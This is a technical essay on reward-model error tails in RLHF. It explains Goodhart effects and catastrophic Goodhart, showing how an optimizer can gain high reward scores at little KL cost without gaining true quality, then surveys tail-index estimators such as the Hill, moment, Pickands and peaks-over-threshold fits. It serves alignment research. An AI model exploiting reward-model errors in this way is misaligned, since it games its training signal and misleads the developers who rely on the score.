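# Estimating the Tail Behavior of Reward Model Errors from Finite Samples

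## Reward model error and why its tail matters

A reward model is a program that reads text, normally a prompt and a response, and returns a single number meant to track how good the response is. Most reward models are language models with a small extra layer that outputs the score. They are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train ChatGPT. People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and an optimizer then adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls this reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Training raises the score, including any part of it that comes from the reward model's error.

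Let U be the score of a text, V its true value (the quality the score should measure), and X the difference between them, the error:

U = V + X

Writing U as V + X assumes nothing, because X is defined as U − V. Assumptions come in when someone makes a claim about how X and V are jointly distributed.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still give a few texts scores that are far too high. Such texts are very rare among ordinary responses, but an optimizer can find them because it searches for high reward U, which can come from high true value V or from high error X. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same decomposition in different notation and gives a rule of thumb. When large errors are common enough, a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal makes it unwise to select more narrowly than roughly the top 14% of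 candidates, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

The important property of X is therefore its tail function, P(X > t), the probability that the error exceeds t, for large t. Only the right tail matters, because the optimizer moves away from texts whose scores are far too low, and at worst it misses a good one.

### Heavy and light tails

Whether a tail is heavy is usually judged by comparison with the exponential distribution. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart define a random variable X as heavy-tailed if, for every μ > 0, the ratio of P(X > t) to exp(−μt) has an infinite limit superior as t grows. Otherwise X is light-tailed, or equivalently, P(X > t) ≤ K·exp(−λt) for some positive K and λ.

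The exponential distribution itself, with P(X > t) = exp(−t), is light-tailed. The standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, a power law. With exponent 3 and smallest value 1, it has P(X > t) = 1/t³. The two are hard to tell apart near the middle. At t = 2, the exponential gives 0.135 and the power law 0.125. At t = 10, the exponential gives 0.00005 and the power law 0.001. At t = 1,000, the probabilities are about 10⁻⁴³⁴ and 10⁻⁹.

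The negative logarithm of the tail function is t for this exponential and 3·ln t for the power law, and it grows like t²/2 for a normal distribution. As t goes to infinity, the ratio of this quantity to t tends to one, zero and infinity, respectively. This limit is the hazard slope. Nair and colleagues prove that a distribution is heavy-tailed exactly when the lower limit of the ratio is zero.

Heavy tails also differ in how heavy they are. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers tails bounded by a multiple of exp(−(t/K)^θ). This bound covers normal tails at θ = 2 and exponential tails at θ = 1, and it allows heavy tails when θ is below 1. The largest of n draws from such a distribution grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ). For n = 1,000, that factor is 2.6 at θ = 2, 6.9 at θ = 1 and 48 at θ = ½. Power-law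 tails are heavier than any on this scale, and extreme value theory ranks them by their shape parameter.

### The price of an extreme score

The exponential is the dividing line because of how developers limit optimization. They usually subtract from the score a multiple of the KL divergence between the model in training and the model it started from. The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over texts x drawn from P. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

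Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, quote an upper bound of ln N − (N − 1)/N on its KL divergence from the original model. The divergence is therefore at most 0.19 nats for best-of-2 and 1.8 nats for best-of-16.

Now suppose an optimizer moves 1% of all probability onto responses that score above 1,000. The simplest way is to multiply the probability of every such response by one large factor and shrink everything else evenly. If responses above 1,000 had probability q before and have probability p afterwards, the cost is

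KL = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 0.01, the second term is about −0.01 in both of the cases below, so the first term decides the matter.

Under the power law with exponent 3, q is 10⁻⁹. The ratio p/q is 10⁷, its logarithm is 16.1, and the total KL divergence is 0.15 nats, less than the bound for best-of-2. Under the exponential tail of scale 1, q is exp(−1000), the logarithm of the ratio is 995, and the total is about 10 nats. Best-of-N would need N above 50,000 to reach that divergence. The mean score rises by a similar amount in both cases, 15 under the power law and 10 under the exponential.

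The comparison slightly overstates the KL divergence needed to gain 10 points in the exponential case, because stretching the whole distribution takes less than moving some of the probability past 1,000. Stretching takes 7.6 nats, which is the minimum for an exponential distribution. The minimum for a standard normal distribution is 50 nats.

The difference grows further into the tail. If one response in 100,000 scores above one million, the contribution to the mean is about the same as before. The KL divergence required is again 10 nats under the exponential tail, but it falls to 0.0003 nats under the power law. In general, gaining c points from scores beyond t requires a probability of about c/t, and the KL divergence is then close to c times −ln P(U > t)/t. As t grows, the second factor tends to the hazard slope. The hazard slope is therefore the KL divergence, in nats, needed for each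 extra point of mean score from the far tail, and it is zero for a heavy tail.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when errors make the score heavy-tailed but true value is light-tailed, a policy (a language model that generates responses) can have an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet have no better true value than that model. The paper also proved that when error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty increases the optimal policy's true value without bound.

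The same boundary appears when KL is not involved. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study whether the measure and the goal still correlate among the candidates with the highest measured values, assuming that the goal and the error are independent. When both are normal, the correlation fades extremely slowly. With an exponential error and a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation reaches exactly zero at some point, after which more selection neither helps nor hurts. With a power-law error whose tail is heavier than the goal's, the correlation turns negative.

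A language model with a limited context window can read only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum, and a bounded distribution cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. This seems right, because the 0.15-nat calculation used the tail function at 1,000 and the average score beyond it, and would give nearly the same result if scores were capped at a million.

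### From the tail of the score to the tail of the error

Anyone with a copy of a reward model can measure U as many times as their compute allows, but computing X also requires V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that the true goal may take too long to compute, be hard to describe, or be unknown. If developers could easily compute V for every response, they would train on it instead of using a reward model. Outside tasks with checkable answers, then, the evidence is nearly always a sample of U, and drawing a conclusion about X from that sample requires a further argument.

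The argument is short when X and V are independent. Choose a number c such that V exceeds −c with probability at least one half. Such a c always exists; any −c below the median of V will do. Whenever X > t + c and V > −c, the sum U exceeds t. By independence the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities, so

P(U > t) ≥ P(X > t + c)·P(V > −c) ≥ ½·P(X > t + c)

This inequality bounds the tail of the error, which we can't observe, using the tail of the score, which we can. If c = 2 and one text in 10,000 scores above 10, then at most two in 10,000 have an error above 12. If P(U > t) ≤ K·exp(−λt), then P(X > s) ≤ 2K·exp(λc)·exp(−λs), which is an exponential bound with the same rate λ. So a light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error, without any assumption about the tail of V.

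The argument works without full independence, provided that some fixed fraction δ of the texts with very large errors have true value above −c. The factor ½ then becomes δ, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The inference fails if the most overrated texts are also the worst, with true value falling as much as the error rises.

The extreme case is V = Z − X, where the error X follows the power law with exponent 3 and Z is an independent standard normal variable. The score U = V + X then equals Z, so the scores are exactly normal and no sample of them, however large, contains any information about the error. A text with an error of 1,000 has a true value of about −1,000 and an ordinary score near zero. Kwa and colleagues mention that U could be light-tailed while X and V are both heavy-tailed, but set this case aside as unusual. The inequality rules it out when error and value are independent.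 However, Kwa and colleagues also think error and value are probably dependent in practice, so the inequality is less reassuring than it looks.

In the exact-cancellation example, optimizing U does no harm, because selecting for high U selects for high Z, and average true value rises with it. Other kinds of dependence between error and true value can do damage even when neither has a heavy tail. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre texts with large positive errors, and average true value levels off however high the threshold is set. (They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the normal error favors the best texts within the band. It levels off either way.) Making the tail of the error depend on the goal can be far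 worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but optimization drives the expected goal to minus infinity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has a coupled example with a power-law error in which the goal falls toward zero, and falls faster the lighter the error's tail is. Measuring the tail of a reward model's errors therefore does not show how those errors relate to quality.

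A heavy-tailed U is also ambiguous, because it shows that the error X or the true value V (or both) has a heavy tail, but not which. If U exceeds t, then X or V must exceed t/2, so P(U > t) ≤ P(X > t/2) + P(V > t/2). This bound holds with or without independence, and it implies that two light-tailed variables cannot have a heavy-tailed sum. If V follows a power law and X is standard normal, for example, the score is heavy-tailed but the error is not, and the enormous scores belong to texts with high true value. Kwa and colleagues give the case of a trading agent whose reward is its profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

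The ambiguity goes away if V is bounded, as it is when an answer is either right or wrong. If V always lies between −b and b, then P(U > t) lies between P(X > t + b) and P(X > t − b). The score and the error therefore have the same type of tail, however they depend on each other.

### Which texts, and which zero

Every probability so far has been over texts drawn at random from some source, called the reference distribution. The tail of a reward model is defined only relative to this distribution. For example, if a reward model scores each text by its length in words, its scores have an exponential tail when the texts come from a source that stops after each word with probability 1/100, and a power-law tail when they come from a collection of documents whose lengths follow a power law.

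For the results on KL divergence, the relevant reference distribution is the model from which training starts, together with its prompts, because the KL penalty measures distance from that distribution. Random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) are easy to generate, but they don't come from this distribution. Kwa and colleagues scored random strings and model-generated text with the same reward model, and the two samples had visibly different tails.

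Evidence also suggests that reward models err differently as RLHF changes the language model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seed. Accuracy on held-out data was nearly the same, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They then ran RLHF on a summarization task and compared how pairs of these reward models ranked the language model's responses as it changed. Agreement between the rankings fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak. A tail estimate based on the starting model's responses may therefore be a poor guide to reward errors on the responses of a model that training has changed a lot.

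The last complication is that reward scores have no fixed zero point. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer response i to response j is 1/(1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))), where r is the score. A lead of 5 points means odds of about 148 to 1. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, as Lambert notes. Because people compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, and the comparisons would not reveal it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this invariance and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

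This does not affect training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions differing only by a prompt-dependent amount have the same optimal policy under a KL constraint. But it can distort tail measurements that pool scores across prompts. Suppose that within each prompt the scores are normal with standard deviation 1, and that the prompts' constants follow the power law with exponent 3. About one pooled score in 8,000 will exceed 20, and the pooled distribution will be heavy-tailed, even though no single prompt has a heavy tail and every predicted preference is the same as if the constants were all zero. The error X = U − V has the same indeterminacy, since it includes any constant in U that V does not share.

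Researchers can avoid the problem by sampling many responses to one prompt, or by subtracting each prompt's median score before pooling. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own zero. During training, they therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls every pair toward a common center. Reward models trained on labels for single texts, such as toxicity ratings, do not have an arbitrary zero.

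Even with one prompt and one constant, the choice of zero can affect an estimate. Adding a constant to every score does not change whether the tail is heavy or light, but it does change the ratios between scores. For example, a score of 20 is twice a score of 10, but adding 100 to both reduces the ratio to 1.09. Any estimator that works with logarithms of scores depends on these ratios, and therefore on the constant, which the comparisons do not determine.

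## The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975, is the usual way to estimate how heavy a power-law tail is. It divides each of the largest observations in a sample by a threshold and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The average estimates the shape parameter ξ, which equals 1/α for a power law with exponent α, so an exponent of 3 means ξ ≈ 0.33.

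### Derivation

Hill assumed that the tail function is exactly c·x^(−α) above some level u, and assumed nothing about the distribution below u. An observation above u then exceeds x with probability (x/u)^(−α), which corresponds to a density of α·u^α·x^(−α−1). For k observations above u, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of their joint density, read as a function of α) is

k·ln α − α·Σ ln(xᵢ/u) − Σ ln xᵢ

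Only the first two terms involve α. Their derivative is zero when k/α = Σ ln(xᵢ/u), so the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ = 1/α is the average of ln(xᵢ/u). Hill's likelihood also contains c, but the notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* show that maximizing over both α and c gives the same estimate of α.

In practice nobody knows u. Analysts sort the n observations from largest to smallest, X₍₁₎ ≥ X₍₂₎ ≥ …, choose a number k, and use the next observation down as the threshold:

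H = (1/k)·Σ ln(X₍ᵢ₎/X₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over i = 1, …, k

Suppose the top three scores are 10, 9 and 8, and the next one is 7. The logs of their ratios to 7 are 0.357, 0.251 and 0.134. The mean of these is H = 0.25, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 4.

The logarithm of a power-law variable has an exponential tail. Here P(ln(X/u) > y) = exp(−y/ξ), so H is an average of k exponential variables with mean ξ. An exponential variable's standard deviation equals its mean, so the standard error of H is ξ/√k. The standard error is about 0.14 in the example, where three scores are too few for a precise estimate, and 0.01 when ξ = 0.33 and k = 1,000.

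Overestimating α and underestimating it are not equally harmful. Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, point out that overestimating α makes extreme events look far too rare. If the true exponent is 3 and the estimate is 3.6, the extrapolated probability of an observation 1,000 times the threshold is too small by a factor of 63. They therefore multiply the estimated exponent by 1 − θ for some chosen θ. For an exact power law, the chance that the reduced exponent is still too high is at most exp(−k·f(θ)), where f(θ) = −θ − ln(1 − θ). With k = 200 and θ = 0.2, this bound is about 1%. They also prove that, for large samples, no estimator that uses the same top k observations and whose estimate does not depend on the unit of measurement can make this chance shrink at a faster exponential rate without more bias.

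### Choosing k

Real tails follow a power law only approximately, and only far out. For H to converge to ξ, k has to grow without limit as the sample size n grows, while k/n shrinks to zero. H then converges for any tail of the form x^(−α)·L(x), where L is a slowly varying factor such as a logarithm. The observations need not be independent, since *How to Make a Hill Plot* (Drees, de Haan and Resnick, 2000) lists several kinds of time series for which H also converges.

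None of this tells an analyst which k to use on the sample at hand. A small k makes the estimate noisy, and a large k brings in observations from the part of the distribution where the power law fails. *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* works out the trade-off for tails of the form

P(X > x) ≈ c·x^(−α)·(1 + d·x^(−β))

where d and β describe the departure from a pure power law. With threshold u, the bias of H is about −d·β·u^(−β)/(α(α + β)). The variance is about ξ²/k, and k is about n·c·u^(−α). At the best threshold the typical error shrinks like n^(−β/(α+2β)).

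The error can shrink very slowly. For an exact power law it shrinks like n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. Adding a constant to every observation from a power law with exponent 3 gives a departure term with β = 1. The error then shrinks like n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data. If the power law starts at 1 and the constant is also 1, the best k in a sample of one million is only about 500.

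The formula for the best threshold requires d and β, which are also unknown. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 selection procedures and consider these second-order terms too hard to estimate to be useful in data analysis. They also reject rules that keep a fixed percentage of the sample, since the fraction should fall as the sample grows. In their running example of 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padova, the 100-year rainfall computed from the Hill estimate rises steadily as k increases, while the one computed from a threshold fit barely changes.

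Many analysts choose k by eye. They draw a Hill plot, which shows H against k, look for a flat stretch, and read ξ off it. Drees and colleagues show that this works well for 5,000 draws from an exact power law with ξ = 1. The right side of the plot, where k is large, is at 1, as it should be, because the best choice for an exact power law is to use nearly all the draws. They then plot 5,000 draws from a symmetric stable distribution (one of the family of possible limits for sums of independent variables) with ξ = 5. Here the bias grows roughly in proportion to k, so the plot slopes instead of leveling off, and Drees and colleagues write that nobody could confidently read the true value from it.

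They advise drawing a second plot with k on a logarithmic scale, which gives more room to small values of k. They prove that in large samples the curve stays near the true ξ over a greater share of this plot's width, except when the tail is an exact power law, where the ordinary plot does better. Since nobody knows in advance which case applies, they recommend drawing both. *Smoothing the Hill Estimator* (Resnick and Stărică, 1997) proposes smoothing the curve. Bad cases are common enough to have a nickname, "Hill horror plots". *Inference about the tail of a Distribution* (Nuyts, 2010) mentions the nickname and proposes a modified estimator for several cases, including data that an external cutoff confines to a finite range.

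### A flat stretch in the wrong place

A plot that looks stable at the wrong value is worse than one that slopes, because the analyst has no warning of the error. Another example in Drees and colleagues shows how this can happen. Its tail function falls like 1/(x·ln x), a power law with ξ = 1 and an extra logarithm.

Take the tail function to be exactly 1/(x·ln x) wherever that is below 1. For observations above a threshold u, the log ratio ln(X/u) exceeds y with probability

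exp(−y)·ln u/(ln u + y)

Under a pure power law with ξ = 1, the formula would be exp(−y) alone. The extra factor is below 1, so the log ratios are too small on average and H is too low. Averaging the log ratios under the formula gives an expected H of 0.75 at u = 10, which 4% of observations exceed.

In a sample of 5,000, the expected H drifts only from 0.75 at k = 200 to 0.69 at k = 600. The standard error falls from 0.05 to 0.03 over that range, so the drift is hard to see, and an analyst could reasonably report a stable value of about 0.7. That corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4 and a finite mean, although the real distribution has an infinite mean.

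More data helps only a little. For large u, the shortfall is about 1/ln u, so getting within 0.05 of the truth requires a threshold of about 66 million, which only about one observation in a billion exceeds.

### Dependence on the zero of the scale

H uses only ratios of scores, so multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves H unchanged, but adding a constant to every score changes it. If every score in the earlier example rises by 10, the top scores become 20, 19 and 18 over a threshold of 17, and H falls from 0.25 to 0.11. If every score falls by 5 instead, the top scores become 5, 4 and 3 over a threshold of 2, and H rises to 0.67. Shifting the scores can give H any positive value, because the ratios grow without limit as the amount subtracted approaches 7, and they approach 1 as the amount added grows.

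Since comparisons leave a reward model's zero undetermined, two reward models that agree on every predicted preference can have completely different Hill estimates.

The effect fades far enough into a power-law tail. Adding a constant s to every observation changes H by about −s/(u(α + 1)) once u is much larger than s. But when s and u are of similar size, the error is large. For example, the top 1% of a power law with exponent 3 and minimum 1 starts at 4.6. Adding 10 to every observation lowers the expected H for that top 1% from 0.33 to 0.13. *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator* (2009) shows similar systematic errors on an exact power law with exponent 2.36.

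The Hill estimator can also perform poorly when the data have a natural-looking zero. Aban and Meerschaert (2001), in *Shifted Hill's Estimator for Heavy Tails*, simulated 1,000 samples of 20,000 observations each from a symmetric stable distribution with exponent 1.8, so the true ξ was 0.556. The Hill estimates averaged 0.43 at k = 250 and 0.36 at k = 750. At k = 750, their standard deviation was 0.015 and the highest estimate was 0.40. These estimates clustered around an exponent of 2.8, which would mean a finite variance, but the actual variance is infinite. Subtracting the median would not have changed the estimates, because the median was already zero.

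Aban and Meerschaert instead fit C·(x − s)^(−α) to the top observations and estimate the shift s together with α. Adding a constant to the data then changes s by the same amount and leaves α unchanged. On the same samples, the shifted estimator averaged 0.62 at k = 250, 0.59 at k = 500 and 0.53 at k = 750. Its standard deviation was more than three times the ordinary estimator's, which seems acceptable given that its estimates are near the correct value. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, apply Hill's formula separately for each prompt to the gap between each score and the maximum possible score, which measures a different property of the distribution.

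### Readings on light tails

The derivation assumes a power law. Without one, the formula still returns an estimate, which can't be negative if the threshold is positive, because the formula averages the logarithms of ratios that are all at least 1. Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan (1989) prove in *A Moment Estimator for the Index of an Extreme-Value Distribution* that H converges to ξ when ξ is positive and to zero otherwise. H should therefore approach zero on normal, exponential or uniform data.

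On normal data, the Hill estimate H approaches zero very slowly as the fraction of the sample used, k/n, shrinks. For a standard normal distribution, numerical integration gives an expected H of 0.130 for the top 1% of observations, 0.083 for the top 0.1%, and 0.04 for the top one in a million. When k/n is small, H is roughly 1/(2·ln(n/k)), so halving it requires squaring the fraction, for example by going from one in a thousand to one in a million.

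Other distributions with ξ = 0 produce larger Hill estimates. The top 1% of an exponential distribution with scale 1 gives 0.18, compared with a published estimate of 0.20 for the open reward model Starling. The standard lognormal gives 0.34, slightly more than the 0.33 of a power law with exponent 3. The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its tail is lighter than that of any power law.

The standard error of H measures only sampling noise, so a confidence interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a power law. With 10,000 observations from the top 1% of a normal distribution, H would be 0.130 with a standard error of about 0.001. This estimate is about a hundred standard errors above zero, even though a normal distribution has no power-law tail.

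*Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015) reports more extreme cases from simulations. For symmetrized gamma distributions, whose tails are exponential, the estimates averaged 0.37, 0.65 and 1.39 in three settings, values that would normally suggest a very heavy tail. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) suggests, as a rule of thumb, considering models other than a power law when the estimate of ξ is below 0.3, unless theory clearly predicts a power law. The rule is sensible but not sufficient, because it would not flag the lognormal, whose estimate was 0.34.

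A small estimate is not evidence against a power law either. Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom has a power-law tail with ξ = 0.1. In simulations by Drees and colleagues with samples of 1,000, the typical error was about 0.1, as large as ξ itself, even with the best fixed k, which an analyst could not have known.

### Estimators that allow ξ at or below zero

*Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) warns against using Hill plots to establish that data are heavy-tailed, and recommends plots of the moment estimator for that purpose, citing Resnick. This is the estimator that Dekkers and colleagues introduced. Let M₁ be the Hill estimate H, and let M₂ be the average of the squared log ratios. The moment estimate is

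M₁ + 1 − ½·(1 − M₁²/M₂)^(−1)

The terms after M₁ correct the Hill estimate. If the log ratios are exponential, as under a power law, M₂ is about 2·M₁² and the correction is about zero. If the distribution has a finite maximum and ξ is below zero, the log ratios vary less relative to their mean, so M₂ is smaller than 2·M₁² and the correction is negative. As the sample grows, M₁ converges to the larger of ξ and zero, and the correction converges to the smaller, so their sum converges to ξ whatever its sign.

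When ξ is zero or more, the standard error is √(1 + ξ²)/√k. At ξ = 0.33 that is about three times the Hill estimator's. On normal data the proof of this standard error requires k to be small compared with (ln n)², which is only 191 for a sample of one million. The moment estimator also still depends on the zero of the scale. For the scores 10, 9 and 8 over 7 it gives −2.9, and after adding 10 to each it gives −2.7. (With three observations neither figure means anything, but the difference would not be there if the zero didn't matter.)

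An older estimator by Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, avoids the problem by using differences between observations:

(1/ln 2)·ln[(X₍ₖ/₄₎ − X₍ₖ/₂₎)/(X₍ₖ/₂₎ − X₍ₖ₎)]

Each time the tail probability is halved, an exponential distribution's threshold rises by the same amount (ln 2 for scale 1), so the two differences between successive thresholds are about equal and the Pickands estimate is about zero. Under a power law, each difference is 2^ξ times the one before, so the base-2 logarithm of their ratio gives ξ. If the differences shrink, the estimate is negative. Adding a constant to the data or multiplying the data by a positive constant doesn't change the estimate, because it depends only on the ratio of the differences. *On the Estimation of the Extreme-Value Index and Large Quantile Estimation* (Dekkers and de Haan, 1989) gives conditions under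 which the estimator is consistent and approximately normal.

The table shows the value each formula gives for the top 1% of a sample so large that sampling noise is negligible.

| Distribution | True ξ | Hill | Moment | Pickands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus 10 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Standard lognormal | 0 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
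| Exponential, scale 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Standard normal | 0 | 0.13 | −0.08 | −0.11 |

The Hill estimator gives 0.13 both for a normal distribution and for a power law with 10 added, while the other two estimators easily distinguish them. Those two give negative values on normal data, which is also an error, but a known one. Belzile and Davison note that normal tails approach their limiting shape so slowly that their ξ is negative for all practical purposes. None of the three estimates ξ correctly for the lognormal at this depth.

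The Pickands estimator looks best on bias alone, but it is noisy because it uses only three of the top k observations. On an exponential tail, its standard error is about 3.6/√k, against 1/√k for the moment estimator. With k = 1,000, the standard errors are 0.11 and 0.03, so a Pickands estimate of −0.11 from normal data would be only one standard error from zero. Gösgens and colleagues likewise find that a rescaled Pickands estimator is worse than a rescaled Hill estimator at avoiding overestimates of α when both have the same bias and k. Their comparison covers only power-law tails, where Hill's assumption is true.

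## Fits above a threshold and tests of tail type

The peaks-over-threshold method estimates ξ from the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. Like the Pickands estimator, it does not depend on a reward model's arbitrary zero, but it is less noisy because it uses every score above the threshold.

The analyst picks a threshold u, keeps the m scores above it, and subtracts u from each. The results are the exceedances. The analyst then fits the generalized Pareto distribution to them, which gives the probability that an exceedance is larger than x as

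(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−x/σ). The scale σ sets the size of a typical exceedance, and ξ is the shape parameter.

The formula is exact for some distributions. If scores follow the power law with exponent 3, the exceedances over u have ξ = 1/3 and σ = u/3. Exponential scores give ξ = 0 at every threshold, with σ equal to their scale. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 give ξ = −1 and σ = 1 − u.

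### The theorem behind the method

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from 1974 and 1975, explains why one family of curves fits so many tails. For a wide class of distributions there are a number ξ and a positive scale σ(u) such that, as u approaches the top of the distribution's range,

P((Y − u)/σ(u) > x, given Y > u) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)

Let b(t) be the level that a score exceeds with probability 1/t. The theorem holds when some positive function a(t) makes (b(ty) − b(t))/a(t) converge, as t → ∞, to (y^ξ − 1)/ξ for every y > 0, or to ln y when ξ = 0. This means that the gaps between successive high quantiles must approach a regular pattern, which the Pickands estimator measures at y = 2.

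Belzile and Davison give a simpler version for smooth distributions, using the hazard h(t), the rate at which −ln P(Y > t) rises at t. If the slope of 1/h(t) converges as t grows, the limit is ξ, and 1/h(u) can serve as the scale σ(u).

Nearly all textbook continuous distributions meet the condition. It fails if scores are whole numbers and each further point halves the probability, because the distribution of exceedances keeps its steps at every threshold and never approaches a smooth curve. It also fails if the tail function falls like 1/ln t, which is too heavy a tail for any finite ξ.

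The theorem sorts the tails it covers into three classes:

- ξ > 0: the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ, up to a slowly varying factor.
- ξ = 0: exceedances become exponential after rescaling. The normal, exponential, gamma and lognormal distributions all belong here.
- ξ < 0: scores have a finite maximum, and the fitted curve ends at σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

### The precision of 30,000 scores

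Analysts usually fit ξ and σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that maximize

−m·ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ)·Σ ln(1 + ξxᵢ/σ)

where the xᵢ are the exceedances. For ξ above −½, the estimate of ξ is approximately normal in large samples, with standard error (1 + ξ)/√m.

Suppose a researcher has 30,000 independent scores. The top 5% gives 1,500 exceedances and, at ξ = 0, a standard error of 1/√1500, or 0.026. The top 1% gives 300 exceedances and a standard error of 0.058. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.05 and ±0.11, so an estimate of zero from the top 1% is compatible with a power law of exponent 10 but not exponent 3.

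If the tail is a power law with exponent 3, the standard error from the top 5% is 0.034, four times the Hill estimator's. It is larger because the threshold fit allows ξ to be zero or negative and ignores where zero lies on the scale.

Comparing two tails takes more data than measuring one. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ requires about 1,570 exceedances from each source. If the threshold is at the top 5%, that means about 31,400 scores from each source, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

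These standard errors leave out the error from using a finite threshold. Belzile and Davison measured this error by fitting the generalized Pareto distribution to at least a million exceedances from known distributions, enough to make sampling noise negligible. All the distributions below have ξ = 0 in the limit.

| Distribution | Fitted ξ, top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lognormal | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
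| Stretched exponential, exp(−t^0.75) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Gamma, shape 2 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Standard normal | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

With 1,500 exceedances, the lognormal's 0.25 would be about eight standard errors above zero, and most analysts would report a power law with exponent 4. The fitted value is roughly the slope of 1/h(t) near the threshold, and that slope can approach its limit very slowly. For the tail exp(−√t), the slope is 1/ln(1/p) at the level that a fraction p of scores exceeds. It is 0.33 at the top 5%, the same as for a power law with exponent 3, and still 0.07 at the top one in a million.

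### Choosing the threshold

Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off between noise and bias as choosing k for the Hill estimator. Most distributions change gradually from body to tail, so Belzile and Davison doubt that a correct threshold exists.

If a generalized Pareto distribution fits above a threshold u, then one with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u) fits above any higher threshold v. Two common plots check for this. The mean-excess plot shows the average exceedance over each threshold v. Where the model holds and ξ is below 1, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so it is flat for an exponential tail and rises with slope ½ for a power law with exponent 3. The parameter-stability plot shows the estimate of ξ at each threshold with a confidence interval, and should be level.

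A level stretch in either plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighboring thresholds share most of their exceedances and their estimates move together. The confidence intervals can also be too wide to reveal a slow drift. For example, the lognormal's ξ falls by only 0.03 between the top 5% and the top 1%, which is half the standard error at the higher threshold.

The choice of threshold affects estimates of ξ more than predicted extremes. Belzile and Davison applied 14 threshold selection procedures, all using generalized Pareto fits, to the Padova rainfall data. The estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, while the predicted 100-year rainfall stayed between 108 and 125 millimeters. In their simulations with 2,000 observations, many automatic procedures returned the lowest candidate threshold, which kept the top 20% of the data.

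### Goodness of fit

The Anderson–Darling test checks whether the fitted curve describes the exceedances. It converts each exceedance into Zⱼ, the fitted probability of a smaller one, with the Zⱼ in increasing order. If the fit is right, these values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The statistic is

A² = −m − (1/m)·Σ (2j − 1)·[ln Zⱼ + ln(1 − Zₘ₊₁₋ⱼ)]

The logarithms in the Anderson–Darling statistic give extra weight to both ends of the distribution, including the largest scores. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) compared four tests and found that Anderson–Darling was the best at detecting departures from the generalized Pareto distribution. The usual critical values don't apply because the analyst has fitted ξ and σ to the same data. Valid ones come from tables made for this distribution or from simulation.

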